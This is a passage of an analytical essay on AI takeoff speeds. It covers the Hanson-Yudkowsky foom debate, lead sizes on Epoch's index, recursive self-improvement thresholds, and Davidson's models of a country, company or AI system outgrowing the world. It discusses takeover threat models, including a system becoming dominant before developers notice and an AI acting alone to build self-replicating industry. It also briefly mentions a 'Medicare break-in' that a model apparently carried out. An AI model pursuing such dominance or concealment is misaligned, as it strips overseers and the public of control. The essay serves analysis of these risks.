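To overtake everyone else, one project must grow much faster than its rivals and faster than the economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about whether this could happen, first on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and again in a live debate in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* describes the exchange and points readers to a book that collects it. "Foom" is a nickname for a sudden leap in ability. In the typical version, according to *Foom & Doom 1*, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power.

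In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky argued that past growth was a poor guide to what such a system would do. For most of history, the process that made improvements stayed much the same. Evolution, for example, produced better amoebas without changing how evolution worked. An AI system that rewrote its own code would break that pattern. He thought that if such a system could think millions of times faster than people and had molecular factories, it wouldn't need to cooperate with a large society of equals. He expected much less from drugs that each added five IQ points, which he thought might shorten the economy's doubling time to about seven years.

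Hanson replied that Yudkowsky's theory didn't fit history very well. Growth sped up by similar amounts with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, whereas the theory seemed to predict that the first jump would be by far the largest. Hanson thought that farming came from people gradually learning more about plants and animals, and that industry depended on networks of specialists, which could only form once the economy was large and dense enough. He added that being able to change one's own code doesn't mean knowing how to change it usefully.

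Yudkowsky answered that he was talking about how fast designs improve, which population and output may not show. If a new kind of wolf hunted 20% better but needed 10% more food, there might be fewer wolves even though each was a better hunter. This is a fair point about evolution, but it makes his theory harder to test. Hanson's measure also seems more relevant to a contest for control, since a side must eventually turn its better designs into machines, money or weapons.

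Hanson has continued to argue that innovation consists mostly of many small advances. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he points out that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and that the few most cited papers in any academic field receive only a small fraction of its citations. He expects intelligence to work the same way, with most of its value in specialised tools. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) compared a "local singularity", a leap confined to one place, to other dreams of independence such as space colonies. He doubted that people would soon give up the worldwide division of labour that had made them rich.

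If intelligence is mostly a large collection of tools, a project that stops trading with others loses access to most new tools, while one that keeps trading spreads its own inventions to others. A project could avoid this tradeoff only if a few general improvements made it better at almost everything, including finding the next improvement.

The AI systems built since then give each side some support. One language model can write software, discuss history and plan research, which looks more like Yudkowsky's general intelligence than Hanson's box of tools. But building these models took huge data centres and thousands of people, and several companies reached similar results at about the same time. In 2019 Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, while Genewein and colleagues think it might arrive within a decade. The debate is hard to judge more exactly because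 neither man made many clear forecasts, and someone who tried to score them in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* found it painful to search 700 pages for any.

People also disagree about whether anyone would notice such a system in time to stop it. *Contra Hanson on AI risk* discusses the objection that a system becomes dominant only after outgrowing its rivals, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to stop it earlier. The reply is that developers don't know what their models can do until some time after training. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the Medicare break-in, which makes that reply more plausible.

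Even steady growth could take people by surprise. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When it rises from 5 to 15, hardly anyone outside the field notices. A few years later it rises from 66 to 200 at the same rate, and the world changes within a year.

### What a lead is worth

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that a leading project's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage depends on the length of its lead and the speed of the takeoff, his word for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A rival six months behind would have plenty of time to copy the leader if the takeoff lasted decades, but if it lasted days, the leader could complete its takeoff before any rival had started one.

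The value of a lead depends strongly on the speed of growth. The table gives the leader's size relative to a follower on the same path but seven weeks or four months behind.

| Speed of growth | Seven weeks ahead | Four months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Tenfold every year | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Doubling every month | 3 times | 16 times |
| Doubling every week | 128 times | About 170,000 times |

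Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models have stayed at the top of this index for a median of about seven weeks, and open models, whose weights anybody can download, have trailed the best models by about four months. So there is no sign that any one system is pulling away. If effective computing grows tenfold a year, a developer four months ahead has only about twice as much of it as a follower on the same path.

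This evidence covers only models that developers have let others test. A company could have a longer lead internally and use it without releasing anything. Test scores also don't measure a company's chips, customers or influence over governments. Still, several developers would have to fall behind before one could dominate the others through ability alone, and they haven't yet.

Even a long lead may not bring control. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't conquer the Soviet Union or stop the Soviets from building their own bomb. It had few bombs at first and little desire for another war. A side with a much larger advantage and a stronger desire to use it might behave differently.

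### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Current leads could become much more valuable if AI systems made AI research accelerate. Some philosophers have treated this as likely once machines can do the research, but Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Bostrom and David Chalmers haven't justified their assumptions about growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to test those assumptions.

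They describe a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models contribute more to research, and research produces better algorithms. Progress in algorithms accelerates without any more staff or chips if

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

where r is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort. The proportional rise in research effort from one more point on Epoch's index is e. The number of points a model gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, which is one step on a natural logarithmic scale, is c.

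Cunningham and colleagues take r to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate c at 6.5, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. The condition then requires each extra point to make research at least 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since said in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would require more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Faster engineers also don't supply the computing power that research needs for experiments.

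Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining seems reasonable, but it depends heavily on r. They list estimates of yearly algorithmic progress ranging from 2.5-fold for the first stage of training the largest models to tenfold for the whole process. The table shows how the threshold changes across this range if research effort still triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
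|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| Threefold | 15% |
| Tenfold | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But if Claude makes research only twice as productive, the gain is about 4% per point, which is below all three thresholds. Better measurements inside AI companies could therefore change the conclusion in either direction.

The companies' own statements suggest the effect is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers each added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also reported that its Mythos Preview model made better choices than human researchers about what to do next in AI research 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold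 in six months.

Companies that sell the models reported all of these figures themselves. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and OpenAI's figure measures how much computing it now uses for AI coding, not how much that coding produces. A 100-fold rise could also start from a very small share. But a company wouldn't move scarce chips from experiments to coding models unless it thought the models were useful, so the figures are some evidence that the loop is getting stronger.

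In May 2026 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system wouldn't necessarily start a runaway acceleration, because even fully automated research can slow down if each discovery is much harder than the last. In a survey from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and skilled forecasters 8%, that the growth rate of effective computing would triple by 2029.

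A self-sustaining loop might also stop soon after it started, producing a short-lived acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If AI systems made half of the work of training a model almost free, the total cost would fall only by about half, by the logic of Amdahl's law. Some algorithms also help only with a lot of computing power, so a company that invented better ones might have to wait for the chips to use them.

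Finally, the loop could make AI systems much better at improving AI without making them much better at other things, because new algorithms are easy to check and political strategies and factory designs mostly aren't. Some improvements would probably carry over, particularly to mathematics and software. A system good at finding security flaws could do a lot of harm even if it was poor at running an economy.

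### From software to factories

Research that sped itself up would still have to produce factories, power stations or weapons to change who controls the physical world. Tom Davidson considers how this might happen in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He sets aside war and assumes that AI eventually does both mental and physical work. Countries could then use their output to make more workers, who would produce still more output. A simple version of this growth is

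$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where Y₀ is the size of an economy at the start and k is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate is proportional to the economy's size, so larger economies grow faster.

Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40 and initially grow by 6% and 4% a year, and each country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. After 15 years, the larger one produces 600 and the smaller one 100. Eighteen months later, the larger one produces 6,000 and the smaller one about 118. The rule then predicts infinite output within a few months, which is impossible, so it can describe growth only for a limited period.

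This kind of growth puts anyone who starts small at a disadvantage. An AI system with a thousandth of the world's output and the same k would keep falling further behind. To pull ahead, it would need feedback about a thousand times as strong per unit of output.

Trade also makes it harder for one country to outgrow the others. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster than it. Davidson concludes that a country or group of allies would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. He thinks this is possible, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise from leading in AI might bring the American share to about 70%.

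A breakaway country would also have to replace the goods it used to import, such as advanced chips, which no country makes entirely by itself. Davidson thinks a leader might accept a large loss at first if its economy was going to double every year or every week afterwards.

Davidson worries more about the spread of technology. Suppose an American AI company shows a German manufacturer how to use its existing factories to build robots. The robots, and much of the knowledge of how to build them, are then in Germany. The American government could ban such deals, but American companies would lose sales and might lose customers to China. Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He considers this most likely if a group of allies wanted to outgrow authoritarian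 rivals, or if a small group seized power in the leading country.

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems did the research, because no human would know enough to leak them. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everybody else, provided that nobody attacks it or imposes a very strong embargo. Other governments would have strong reasons to do either if they saw what was happening, but they might not see it in time.

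Davidson also considers a single company, which is closer to the case of an AI system acting alone. The company would have to get a monopoly on the most advanced AI, then use it to build machines that could build more machines. The world has about $400 trillion of buildings, equipment and other productive capital. If the company started with $1 trillion of this capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. At one doubling a year, the rate Davidson originally expected soon after AGI arrives, the same growth would take nine years.

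Davidson later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because the company's software might first improve rapidly. He still thinks it unlikely that a company could outgrow the world, partly because it would need to keep its monopoly while it built the factories. Its government would also have strong reasons to stop it, since a company with that much industry could start making weapons.
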